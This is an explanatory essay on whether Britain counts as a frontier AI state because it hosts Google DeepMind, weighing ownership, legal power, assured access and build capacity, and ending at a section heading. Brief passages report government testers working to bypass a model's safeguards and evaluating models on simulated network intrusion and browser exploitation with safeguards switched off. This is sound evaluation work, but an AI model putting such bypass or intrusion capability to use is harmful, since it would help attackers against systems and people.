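# The United Kingdom as host of Google DeepMind, and whether it is a frontier AI state

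## What a frontier state is, and how Britain comes into the question

Google DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory headquartered in London and owned by Alphabet, Google's American parent company. It develops Gemini, one of the three strongest families of AI models available to the public in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, make the other two. Britain is probably the only country outside the United States and China where a laboratory of that rank has its headquarters.

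A frontier state is one that can produce models of that rank, or can decide whether anyone produces them. Having DeepMind's head office in Britain does little to settle whether Britain is one. Much of what British officials and researchers wrote in 2026 reads as if the laboratory were somewhere else. When a parliamentarian asked about the merits of a "Sovereign Frontier Lab", the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that American companies currently provide most frontier capability. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says that the frontier models and most of the computing power "still sit in the US". *24 months*, a newsletter post from UK Sovereign AI, went further and listed the disadvantages of "not having frontier technology companies and infrastructure in our borders".

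These writers presumably know that DeepMind is based in Britain, but they judge frontier status by something other than where a company has its head office. Most of the argument about Britain's standing is over which criteria should count.

### What goes into a model, and where it sits

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in the world at a given time. The companies and laboratories that train such models are frontier developers. The frontier moves as models improve, so a state that reached it once would have to pay again to stay there.

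In rough outline, a developer trains a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months over enormous quantities of text, computer code and images. The calculation gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts such material well. Anyone who has the file of weights and suitable chips can run the model, so for practical purposes the weights are the model. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Compute refers to both the chips used for training or inference and the calculations they perform.

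Engineers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and a machine by how many it performs each second (an exaflop is 10^18 per second). The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford, estimates that frontier models in 2024 used 10,000 times the computing power of those in 2019. That is a little over sixfold growth a year.

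Chips, weights and staff can sit in different countries, within reach of different governments. If a hospital in Leeds uses a commercial American model to draft discharge letters, it never holds the weights. Its requests go to a data centre that might be in Virginia or Slough, and in either case the provider can change the model, reprice it or withdraw it. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a University of Cambridge policy brief from ai@cam, draws a contrast with the pandemic, when having AstraZeneca as a British vaccine maker gave the country some protection while others restricted exports. A provider can switch off an AI service in an afternoon, which nobody abroad can do to a vaccine factory.

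Countries can partly reduce their dependence on foreign developers by using open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights can keep running it whatever the developer or its government later decides. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months, so a country that relied on them would have secure access to slightly outdated models. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting said that businesses can do a lot with such models and domestic hosting. But if companies in another jurisdiction still control the most capable systems, he said, the result is "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty".

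Location can also be misleading about who controls chips. Clifford divided the compute Britain will need into sovereign compute, which the public sector owns or allocates; domestic compute, which is in Britain but privately held; and international compute, which Britain would reach through agreements with friendly states. He expected the sovereign part to be the smallest. In the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to …*, researchers estimate that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity and has sovereign control of around 0.1%. Overseas companies own or control much of the remaining capacity in Britain.

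### Four tests

It is easy to confuse four things a state may have in frontier AI. A state has ownership if it or its nationals own a frontier developer. It has legal power if its laws let it impose requirements on a developer's models, such as testing before release, a delay, or a ban on sending the weights abroad. It has assured access if its government and firms can keep using frontier models even when a foreign company or government wants them to stop. It has the independent ability to build if it has the chips, electricity, data, staff and money to train a frontier model without anyone else's permission.

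Cosine, a British developer, shows that a country can have an AI company that lacks its own chips. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reported that it had signed up BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others to back a planned model, Lumen Sovereign. Cosine trains the model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and would have nothing to train it on if the state stopped lending the machine. The companies that Britain supports are also not always British-owned. Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, reported from freedom of information disclosures that over a third of the firms in the state's main AI fund have American owners. Those firms may train British engineers and pay British taxes, but they don't bring the country closer to owning a frontier developer.

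Britain hosts DeepMind but does not own it. The founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014, and hosting it gives the British government no vote on whether Alphabet releases Gemini or where it keeps the model's weights. In the UK government's *Dame Chi Onwurah Tech Sovereignty Letter Response*, a minister assured the Labour MP in 2026 that companies operating in the UK are subject to UK laws. That is true of companies in every industry, but it gives ministers a say over AI models only where a particular law covers those models.

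The difference between access and assured access became clear in June 2026, when the US government required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. British firms that had been paying for the models lost access to them. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* called the Fable 5 shutdown "the perfect example of the risk".

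The mere possibility of losing access to a technology can change what states do. In a 2026 preprint described in a University of Surrey press release, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because the United States might one day deny others the GPS signal.

For the ability to build, Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, use an analogy with air power. A country can buy foreign fighters, or fly from another country's airfields, and be formidable while the arrangement lasts. If it can't design and build aircraft itself, it will always rely on a foreign partner in the supply chain. They therefore separate a nation's power in AI, meaning all the computing and all the frontier models it can field, from its sovereignty, meaning the share that comes from its own sources:

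compute sovereignty = sovereign computing capacity ÷ total computing capacity

model sovereignty = sovereign frontier models ÷ total frontier models

Clancy and Naugle offer both ratios, which run from 0 to 1, as notional measures and leave the calculation for later work. The Oxford figures allow a rough estimate of the first, since 0.1 divided by 4 gives Britain about 0.025. The second is harder to estimate because it depends on which country Gemini is attributed to.

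### Who leads in December 2026

American companies make the strongest publicly available models, which are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Chinese developers come next. In April, Digital Catapult's *The UK at the AI frontier* (2026) already described the United States and China as dominating frontier development. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, said in a written answer reported by the UK Defence Journal that much of the most advanced AI capability is being developed outside the United Kingdom, in a small number of places, and that this could limit Britain's freedom of action.

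None of the top three models has a British owner, but one comes from a laboratory with its head office in Britain. That is the best simple fact in Britain's favour, though location is not one of the four tests. Location may help with some of them, because people who know how to build frontier models work within commuting distance of Whitehall and British courts have a company to serve papers on. How much either helps depends on who controls the laboratory and what the law allows.

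### British policy from Bletchley to Burnham

- November 2023: Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain also set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.
- January 2025: Keir Starmer's government published Clifford's plan. In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), Starmer endorsed it as a way to make Britain "an AI superpower", and the government promised a new body to support national champions at the frontier.
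- September 2025: Britain and the United States agreed a Technology Prosperity Deal. Alongside it Microsoft, Google and a group with Nvidia's backing pledged investment in British data centres and research.
- April 2026: The government launched the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for British AI companies. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, gave the speech behind Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026).
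- June 2026: Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, spoke of "making sure we are sovereign". Stan (2026), in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*, reported a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, with a supercomputer to arrive in 2030. The American licence order followed on 12 June, and Starmer's resignation on 22 June.
- July 2026: Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, as the UK government's *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* records. Two days later he broke up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce joined the prime minister's own office.
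- October 2026: The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, warned that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer", as Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, reported. The Budget package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund and £120 million for the AI Security Institute.
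- November 2026: Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also records that he had telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and had asked AI companies to be transparent.

Clifford's plan set the most ambitious aim of the period, which was to make Britain "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier by the end of the decade. He didn't expect the market alone to pay for a new challenger, and he held up the industrial planners of 1960s Japan and Singapore as models. He describes DeepMind as one of the country's strengths and a "local AI winner", yet he writes that Britain needs national champions at the frontier. He seems to have taken DeepMind as proof that Britain can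 grow such a company, and perhaps as a lesson in what happens when it doesn't keep one.

His target for public computing was much more modest than the language around it. He asked for the AI Research Resource, the pool of public AI supercomputers, to expand at least twentyfold by 2030, and he assumed that compute requirements would keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, requirements grow twentyfold in a little over two years and about a thousandfold in five. A pool that expanded on his timetable could train useful models every year, but it would fall further behind the frontier.

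Ministers have since described a narrower aim. Narayan's answer of February 2026 put access to "the best global models" first, with British capability built up "where it matters most". In June, Narayan (2026) wrote in *Sovereign AI Fund* that the fund does not seek total self-sufficiency and exists to increase "resilience, choice and influence". When a peer asked the same month whether the fund might invest in a British sovereign model, the reply in Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* listed five priority areas, including "next-generation AI labs and model development". This leaves such an investment possible without promising it. The tone hardened somewhat after the June shutdown. In the October Budget package, Narayan said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", which still allows for considerable reliance on it.

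### What ministers mean by sovereign AI

Parliament has asked the government several times what "sovereign AI" is, and has had one reasonably clear answer. On 19 June 2025 the minister Feryal Clark defined it as Britain's ability to "access, influence or control the development and deployment of critical capabilities" (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Because of the "or", access alone satisfies this definition, so a country that subscribed to an AI service could call itself sovereign even if it owned no developer, regulated none and trained no models.

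Later answers were vaguer. The Commons science committee, which Onwurah chairs, asked Kendall to define sovereign AI capability, assess its current state, and provide a way to measure and track it. In her letter of 18 December 2025, Kendall (2025) wrote that sovereign capability meant making sure Britain had "what it needs to become a global leader in AI". She then listed programmes, including up to £100 million to buy AI hardware from promising British start-ups once it reaches a performance benchmark, and £250 million for free computing for researchers and start-ups. Beyond the list, she offered no assessment, and she gave no measure, so nobody can say whether the spending has made Britain any more sovereign.

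By 23 March 2026 the government had stopped defending any particular wording. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Government Departments* that there was no single internationally agreed definition and that officials were working through the issues. In a Commons debate that month, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Technology Sovereignty*, an MP quoted the digital minister as saying that DSIT was developing a comprehensive definition of digital sovereignty, and four months later Burnham broke up the department.

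Researchers outside government set a stricter standard. ai@cam defines AI sovereignty as a nation's capacity to develop, control and govern the technology according to its own priorities, while Clancy and Naugle define it as the extent of independent national control. Access by subscription would meet neither definition. A usable definition between theirs and Clark's is AI capability that a state can keep using without another state's permission. A public supercomputer already running in Bristol and open weights stored in Britain both meet this definition. Gemini meets it only if Britain has leverage over Alphabet that the US government could not override.

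## Four answers to whether Britain is a frontier state

By the end of 2026, people were giving four answers to whether Britain was a frontier AI state. Some treated DeepMind's presence in London as enough, or nearly enough. Others discounted it because an American company owned the laboratory. Ministers mostly said Britain could manage without a frontier developer if it had leverage, meaning control of something that other states or firms needed. A fourth group, which grew louder after the American order of June 2026, wanted Britain to have a frontier laboratory of its own.

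The argument over hosting is about what Britain already is, whereas leverage and a national laboratory are things it might acquire. So one can consistently say that Britain isn't a frontier state and doesn't need to become one, and several people hold both views.

### Hosting counts

Few people seem to say outright that Britain is a frontier state because DeepMind is there. They tend to assert one premise or another in passing: that people living under British law do frontier research in London, that the know-how stays in the country, or that no country other than the United States and China has as much.

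The warmest assessment comes from Startup Coalition, a lobby group for technology start-ups. Sir Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, decided to keep the company in Britain after Google bought it, and the group's newsletter post of June 2026, *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs*, suggests that this decision could prove "as consequential for Britain as any since 1945". In February, in *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, Narayan (2026) praised "the Deepmind effect in King's Cross", the part of London where the laboratory has its offices. He listed it with the chip designer Arm in Cambridge and the software firm Sage in Newcastle, and credited each with a large rise in opportunity in its home town. Kendall, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, called the country "uniquely placed to thrive and prosper in the age of AI".

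DeepMind's researchers in King's Cross live under British law, but ministers have power over the company's models only where a law covers them. Because Britain hosts the laboratory, Parliament could pass such a law, for example by requiring it to report any large training run that its London staff direct. France and Japan have at most smaller outposts of frontier developers, so their laws would reach much less of the work. Alphabet might respond to such a law by moving the research to California, but it would probably lose some of its best people, which gives it a reason to bargain first.

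The Bennett School (2025), a school of public policy at Cambridge, argues that Britain clearly has access to advanced technology, and that the danger lies in having access without enforcement power. Its examples are a government that can't audit the algorithms managing its energy grids or contest the terms that govern its health data. By that standard, DeepMind's presence in Britain matters only to the extent that it gives ministers enforcement power.

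The know-how premise has better evidence. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, announced that the government had invested in Ineffable Intelligence, a new British company whose founder, David Silver, she called one of the key architects of DeepMind. So at least one person who gained know-how at DeepMind has stayed to start a company that Britain partly owns. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, are critical of the hosting argument, but they note that a newcomer to the frontier needs the accumulated know-how of the existing laboratories, "which money alone does not buy". If so, a country that already has some of it is better off than one that has none. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, an essay on how middle powers might build a frontier laboratory together, also lists technical talent among the things Britain would bring.

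Woodward and Rogoyski warn of a brain drain towards the countries with the most advanced AI infrastructure. But they also cite Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in 2025 alone. The United States seems to attract them less than it did. The lack of chips is a bigger difficulty, because someone who knows how to train a frontier model can't do much with that knowledge without a frontier-sized cluster. Besides know-how, Britain is short of most of what it needs to build frontier models.

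How Britain compares with other countries depends largely on whether companies are classified by owner or by head office. Fortune (2026) wrote that, apart from France's Mistral, whose models lag behind the American ones, Europe has no frontier AI company. That is true by ownership, but by head office Google DeepMind is a British one. If Washington had cut off every American model in June, French users would still have had Mistral, but it is untested whether DeepMind's presence in London would have protected British users' access. Britain is stronger in research talent, while France probably has more assured access to models.

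The people who supply these premises don't draw the conclusion. The Startup Coalition post that praises Hassabis also says Britain lacks "true sovereign capacity in any of the domains that will matter". In the speech where he praised the DeepMind effect, Narayan told founders that Britain must own more technology before it can demand more influence over it. If he is right, hosting an American-owned laboratory does not give Britain that influence. The hosting answer holds only if legal power is the decisive test and British law gives ministers real control over what DeepMind does.

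### Hosting does not count

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, published the fullest case for the opposite view in August 2026. They divide the world into producer states, which in practice are the United States and China, and states that are dependent to varying degrees. They class Britain as "a capable but dependent state" that "hosts no frontier laboratory". They concede that DeepMind began in London, but point out that Alphabet owns it and say that its most capable models are American products.

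Taken literally, the claim about hosting is wrong. DeepMind has its head office in London, so Britain hosts it in the ordinary sense of the word. The two authors plainly know what the laboratory does, since elsewhere in the article they credit it and a Google security team with an AI agent called Big Sleep. In July 2025 the agent found a critical flaw, previously known only to attackers, in the SQLite database engine. The University of Surrey's press release for the article, *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), is better worded. It says Britain has "little in the way of native frontier development" despite being DeepMind's birthplace.

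The slip matters because the article sets out a dilemma for "every state that does not host a frontier AI developer", and Britain does host one. Yet on 12 June Britain lost access to Anthropic's best models, along with Denmark and Peru. Denying that Britain has a laboratory preserves the article's division between host states and dependent ones. It would be better to stop classifying states by where laboratories are located, since a country can evidently host one and still depend on developers elsewhere.

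Official statistics make a similar choice. Koopman (2026), in *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*, reported that the Office for National Statistics counts Google with Anthropic and OpenAI as American providers. In June, 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, and only 12% of those users had developed it themselves. British companies therefore probably license much of the technology they use, and it doesn't become a British asset. Classifying Google as American is sensible for statisticians who want to know which country owns the technology, but it doesn't show ministers which country's courts could have jurisdiction over the researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States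 or China. Gemini is presumably among them, credited to the United States. If so, the index isn't evidence that Britain produces nothing at the frontier, because its compilers had already decided not to count Gemini as British.

Some writers would exclude Britain because they treat sovereignty over AI as a matter of production. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes this as a dominant school of thought but doesn't endorse it as the whole story. On this view, a state is sovereign to the degree that it "builds, owns, and can reproduce" the technology on which AI depends. Only the United States qualifies, and to a lesser extent China. British residents do some of the building at DeepMind, but Britain doesn't own the result and couldn't reproduce Gemini if Alphabet took it away.

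The American government doesn't own Google or Anthropic, which is a problem for anyone who treats ownership as decisive. The government's June order rested on export-control law. If legal power makes the United States a producer state in the sense that worries everyone else, the nationality of the shareholders can't be the whole explanation. Britain also has some legal power over a company with offices and staff in London.

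But the two governments' powers over DeepMind are unlikely to be equal. An American order would bind the parent company, which can instruct its British subsidiary, whereas a British order would bind the subsidiary, and the parent only to the extent that it operates in Britain or needs the British market. If London and Washington gave Alphabet contradictory instructions, the company would have far more to lose by defying Washington. So ownership does matter, mainly because it affects which country's law Alphabet would be more likely to follow in a conflict.

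That is still a prediction. The June order named two Anthropic models but not Gemini, so it gives no direct evidence of what would happen to a laboratory with ties to both countries. It is still defensible to say, roughly, that Britain hosts a frontier laboratory, that an American company owns it, and that the American government probably has the stronger legal hold on its models. In that sense, "capable but dependent" is a fair description. Woodward and Rogoyski's practical conclusion also holds: for a country as well resourced as Britain, the remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical".

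### Leverage is enough

If the exposure is diplomatic, the remedy may be too. This is roughly the government's position, and Narayan has put it most clearly. According to the University of Bristol, he argued at London Tech Week in June 2026 that sovereignty requires enough leverage for a country to make its own choices about the technologies that matter for national security, economic progress and human dignity. He said it doesn't require owning every layer of the AI stack, from energy and chips through data centres and models to applications. Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan* (2026), drawing on his Sunday Times interview, reports that he wants Britain to be able to use global technology "on your terms".

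This can be reconciled with what he said in February about ownership coming first. Britain would own some layers and use its position there to bargain over the layers it doesn't own. He has named a few candidates, including chips and "a sovereign level of data centre capacity", but hasn't said that a frontier model must be one of them. Kendall described the aim as becoming a keystone in the world's technology, "an indispensable partner". She mentioned DeepMind once in her speech on the subject, as part of David Silver's career.

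Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, supply the theory. They wrote the paper for the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, and published it in January, five months before the American order. They define sovereignty as agency and choice: a state's ability to make deliberate decisions about how it integrates, governs and uses AI. Every government, they argue, wants control through domestic capability, access to the best foreign systems, and a coherent set of policies, and no government can get the most of all three at once. For each layer of the stack it must therefore pick one of three postures:

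- **Control** means direct ownership, legal authority or exclusive operational command. It often means making sure that foreign providers can't unilaterally withdraw a critical system.
- **Steer** means shaping what others build, through regulation, procurement, partnerships and standards.
- **Depend** means relying on foreign providers. A government may do this actively, by developing systems jointly or securing a transfer of technology, or passively, by adopting them whole with little ability to change or audit them.

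The paper's case studies are Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, France, India and Brazil, but its scheme applies easily to Britain. Britain depends on the Americans at the model layer and would like to steer. Song and colleagues warn that steering will be "symbolic rather than strategic" if a state can't enforce rules or shape demand. DeepMind's presence might give Britain a more active kind of dependence than other customers have, but only if ministers have negotiated something in return, such as early access or a right to keep a copy of the weights.

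The leverage answer starts from the undisputed premise that no country owns the whole stack. Woodward and Rogoyski note that even the two producer states rely on Taiwanese factories and on advanced lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips, in which the Dutch company ASML leads the world. Some forms of dependence can still be worse than others. The United States has no domestic equivalent of ASML, but it could still switch off Fable 5 for the Netherlands.

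It is harder to defend the premise that Britain has, or could soon have, something that others can't do without. In *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick* (Martin, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell advises smaller powers to build up alternative sources of supply and, separately, to think about what they could use to push back. British policy tends to conflate the two. A public supercomputer in Bristol is a useful alternative source of supply, but it gives the US government no reason to fear a quarrel with Britain.

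Kendall's best example of something others need is Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone and a growing number of AI servers. But the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of Arm, so Arm, like DeepMind, is based in Britain but under foreign control. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute told Martin that talent, universities and start-ups aren't enough, and that Britain still has to build critical technologies on which others depend.

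The AI Security Institute is the other asset people usually mention. Chatham House says it gives Britain an international standing "that capital cannot buy". Jennifer Holly, an Oxford student writing for ConservativeHome during the June shutdown, drew the opposite lesson. She wrote that the institute had tested Fable 5 and made substantial progress towards bypassing the model's safeguards, but the American order then locked out the institute's engineers because they weren't US citizens. That is a fair point against relying on expertise alone, but it doesn't show that expertise is worthless in a negotiation, because the order went out before anyone had negotiated.

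Leverage may not work on a government that isn't thinking about the countries that hold it. The June order covered every foreign person, so staff at ASML and at the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the advanced AI chips lost access to Fable 5. If any two countries had leverage over American AI, it was the Netherlands and Taiwan, yet the order didn't exempt them. Leicht argues that Washington acted for domestic reasons and that the harm to allies was incidental. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a rising share of their revenue abroad, which ought to discourage them from cutting customers off, but that the order showed a regulator can override a company's commercial interest.

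Defenders of leverage can answer that it was never supposed to prevent every interruption, but might shorten one or get a country exempted. During the shutdown, TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* reported that American and EU officials had discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, while the Trump administration was said to be unwilling to heed British pleas. Perhaps the EU's greater weight got it a better hearing, but a single report from the middle of a crisis is weak evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves recommend that governments negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy when access fails. Leicht, though pessimistic about Washington, still thinks that leverage and access deals offer the best chance of a good outcome.

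Bargaining for access can also reduce a country's freedom in foreign policy. Song and colleagues cite the United Arab Emirates, which got secure access to American computing by accepting export controls and limits on its cooperation with China. Such terms undermine the purpose of the bargain if the country wanted access so that it could make its own choices. Oliver Ilott, a senior official in what was then the technology department, told London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models, according to the University of Bristol. This might make Britain a valued customer, but a sudden loss of those models would then do more harm.

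Two other advocates of the approach put more weight on limiting the damage, and neither calls for a British frontier model. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies layer by layer, diversifies its suppliers and makes sure it can switch between them. Chatham House would have Britain keep enough computing at home to run critical services, and share any surplus with start-ups, universities and allied middle powers.

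Assured access is the decisive test here. Someone who accepts the leverage answer can concede without worry that Britain isn't a frontier state, as long as British hospitals and banks can count on using the AI systems that frontier states make. That condition looks harder to meet after June 2026 than it did when Song and colleagues wrote.

### Britain needs a frontier laboratory of its own

Leicht, a sceptic, sets out the argument most clearly. If the best AI systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage over everyone with second-best systems, and no ally can rely on the United States to share them, then a country must own a frontier system or be vulnerable to those who do. He thinks the conclusion follows and that the dispute is over the premises, which the events of 2026 had made more plausible. Advocates also need the premise that a country like Britain could build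 such a system.

Several people who seem to hold this view ask for less than it requires. The Startup Coalition post says that the government's measures are "the right answers" but "completely the wrong magnitude", and many zeros short. Those measures are the investment fund, the hardware plan and the testing institute, and enlarging them all would give Britain a bigger version of the leverage policy. BAE Systems' *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model* (2026) calls for a model "built and hosted entirely on UK soil". Google could meet that specification by training a version of Gemini in a British data centre. BAE presumably wants more, and it has an interest in the answer because it is one of the companies backing Cosine's planned model. Holly comes closer to the view, calling domestic AI power "the only solution", but doesn't say who should build it.

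Kendall argued in UK Sovereign AI's *24 months* that a country depends on others for some of its defence if it can't "run, evaluate and secure" advanced AI for itself. Her list omits training, which is where the ministers differ from those who want a national laboratory.

Does a country need the very best models? The evidence from cyber security is mixed. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, on a simulated company network that an attacker has to cross in 32 steps. As Woodward and Rogoyski report, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. It got all the way through in one attempt out of ten, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. In a separate test on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code in Google's browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most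 serious kind of break-in. The best closed models managed it on about twenty. (The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap.)

A defender with only the open model would have been at a real disadvantage that summer. But much defensive work, such as sorting logs or deciding which flaws to patch first, doesn't need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that second-best capability gives a country "a floor, not parity".

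Settling for the floor is much cheaper. By the cited estimates, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, and the cost of frontier training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Together, these rates mean reproducing a year-old frontier model costs about a tenth as much as training a current one. Whether a year's lag is tolerable depends on the model's use. It is probably fine for drafting letters but dangerous for defending a power grid against an attacker with a current model.

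Some also doubt the premise that America is unreliable. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* (2026) cites Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, who was "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would choose to suspend digital services in Europe or Britain. He may be right about deliberate coercion, but in June British users lost access to two models even though Washington had no quarrel with Britain. Access returned within weeks, so the loss might have been a one-off. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they find it works, and that Washington has since set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release.

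Most critics focus on feasibility. Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) calls a sovereign British equivalent "a mistake", because Britain can't match the scale and capital of the United States or China, and proposes a national open-source laboratory instead. In 2023 the institute's founder, Tony Blair, and the former Conservative leader William Hague had made a more ambitious proposal, urging the government to create a national laboratory able to work at the cutting edge. Times Higher Education reported that they put DeepMind's budget at about £1 billion a year before its merger with the rest of Google's AI research. They also warned that it was better not to fund such a laboratory at all than to fund it too little to matter globally. At DeepMind's pre-merger rate of spending, the whole £500 million Sovereign AI Fund would have lasted about six months, and costs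 at the frontier have since risen several times over.

Leicht agrees that no single middle power could do it. He roughly estimates that a joint project would cost $500 billion over four years, and he doesn't consider that absurd for a coalition of rich countries. He points out that Germany, which is notoriously slow at infrastructure, built liquefied gas terminals within ten months of the 2022 gas shock. Governments can move quickly when they are frightened enough, but so far none has been that frightened about AI.

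#### The Airbus analogy

Advocates of a joint laboratory usually cite Airbus. In the late 1960s, European aircraft makers were each too small to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. According to *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, pooled their money and expertise in one consortium. Governments carried much of the early financial risk and committed to buying aircraft. Each country specialised, with Britain making the wings. The first aircraft, the A300, won customers from American rivals.

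Tan and colleagues propose to do the same for AI with about ten countries, including Britain. Each would nominate a company, a public laboratory or a partnership. A joint Public AI Company would do the expensive early training, share chips and staff, and sell through a single interface. National companies would then adapt the models and run them in local data centres, much as Iberia or Japan Airlines owns and flies the aircraft it buys. Britain would own part of a developer and hold model weights on its own soil that the United States could not recall. It could build frontier models only while the partners stayed together.

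Leicht uses the ownership part of the analogy. The public takes the early risk and in return owns a laboratory that might be worth a lot, and governments could later sell part of it.

The comparison with Airbus is weaker for the product. Airlines fly an aircraft for twenty years or more, but a frontier model is overtaken within months, so an AI consortium would have to keep launching the equivalent of a new A300. Demand is another problem. Airlines wanted an alternative to the American manufacturers, while AI users already have several American suppliers and free open-weight models. In 2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France. Tan and colleagues accept that Airbus succeeded because it met a clear need. They suggest starting with four laboratories instead of twenty, using existing open models, and leaving a $2 billion frontier model for later. That is prudent, but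 their company wouldn't be a frontier developer for some time.

Leicht doubts that Britain would reliably join such a coalition. He also expects Washington to try to break up any such coalition by offering individual members data centres and exemptions from export controls, and he names Britain as a likely recipient. He proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form that a defector can't take back.

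The history of Airbus gives some support to his doubts, because Britain ended up with skilled jobs at a company it doesn't own, as it has in AI. The British government pulled out of the project in 1969. British Aerospace joined ten years later, and its successor, BAE Systems, sold its 20% stake in 2006. Airbus still makes wings in Wales, but the British state holds no shares in the company, unlike the French, German and Spanish states.

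A purely British laboratory would face the same temptation to sell. Tan and colleagues list DeepMind and Silo as examples of the threat of foreign acquisition. Silo, a Finnish company, used publicly funded supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. Dan Howl of BCS, the professional body for computing, told Martin that the real test for British start-ups will come when they get bids from New York and California. Ministers could make a veto over any sale a condition of public investment, but they would then have to keep funding growth that a foreign buyer would otherwise have financed.

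On this answer, Britain is a frontier state only if it can build frontier models independently, and ownership matters because it preserves that ability. Advocates of this answer seldom mention that DeepMind could be a source of staff. A British laboratory would need several hundred people who have trained frontier models before, and most of those already living in Britain probably work, or used to work, at DeepMind.

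### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much independence is worth paying for. Most of the rest turns on seven questions of fact:

1. Who decides what DeepMind trains and releases, and where its weights are kept? If people in London can decide any of this against the wishes of Alphabet's management, the hosting answer gains a good deal.
2. What could British law or existing agreements make the laboratory do, and would that hold if Washington ordered the opposite?
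3. How did the United States cut off two models in June 2026, could it do the same to Gemini, and did any ally's leverage make a difference?
4. Can Isambard-AI and Britain's other public machines train a frontier model, or only run and adapt models that others have trained?
5. When American companies pay for data centres in Britain, who controls the chips in a dispute?
6. Has the AI Security Institute's expertise ever won Britain access or a concession that it would not otherwise have got?
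7. How far behind the frontier are British-owned developers, and what would a national laboratory need in order to catch up and stay there?

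## Who controls Google DeepMind

Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind and so has legal control of it. But people in London ran much of the lab for years after its sale, and the argument that hosting it makes Britain a frontier AI state depends on some of that practical control remaining there. Most of the practical control over Gemini seems to have moved to California by August 2026.

### From London start-up to Google division

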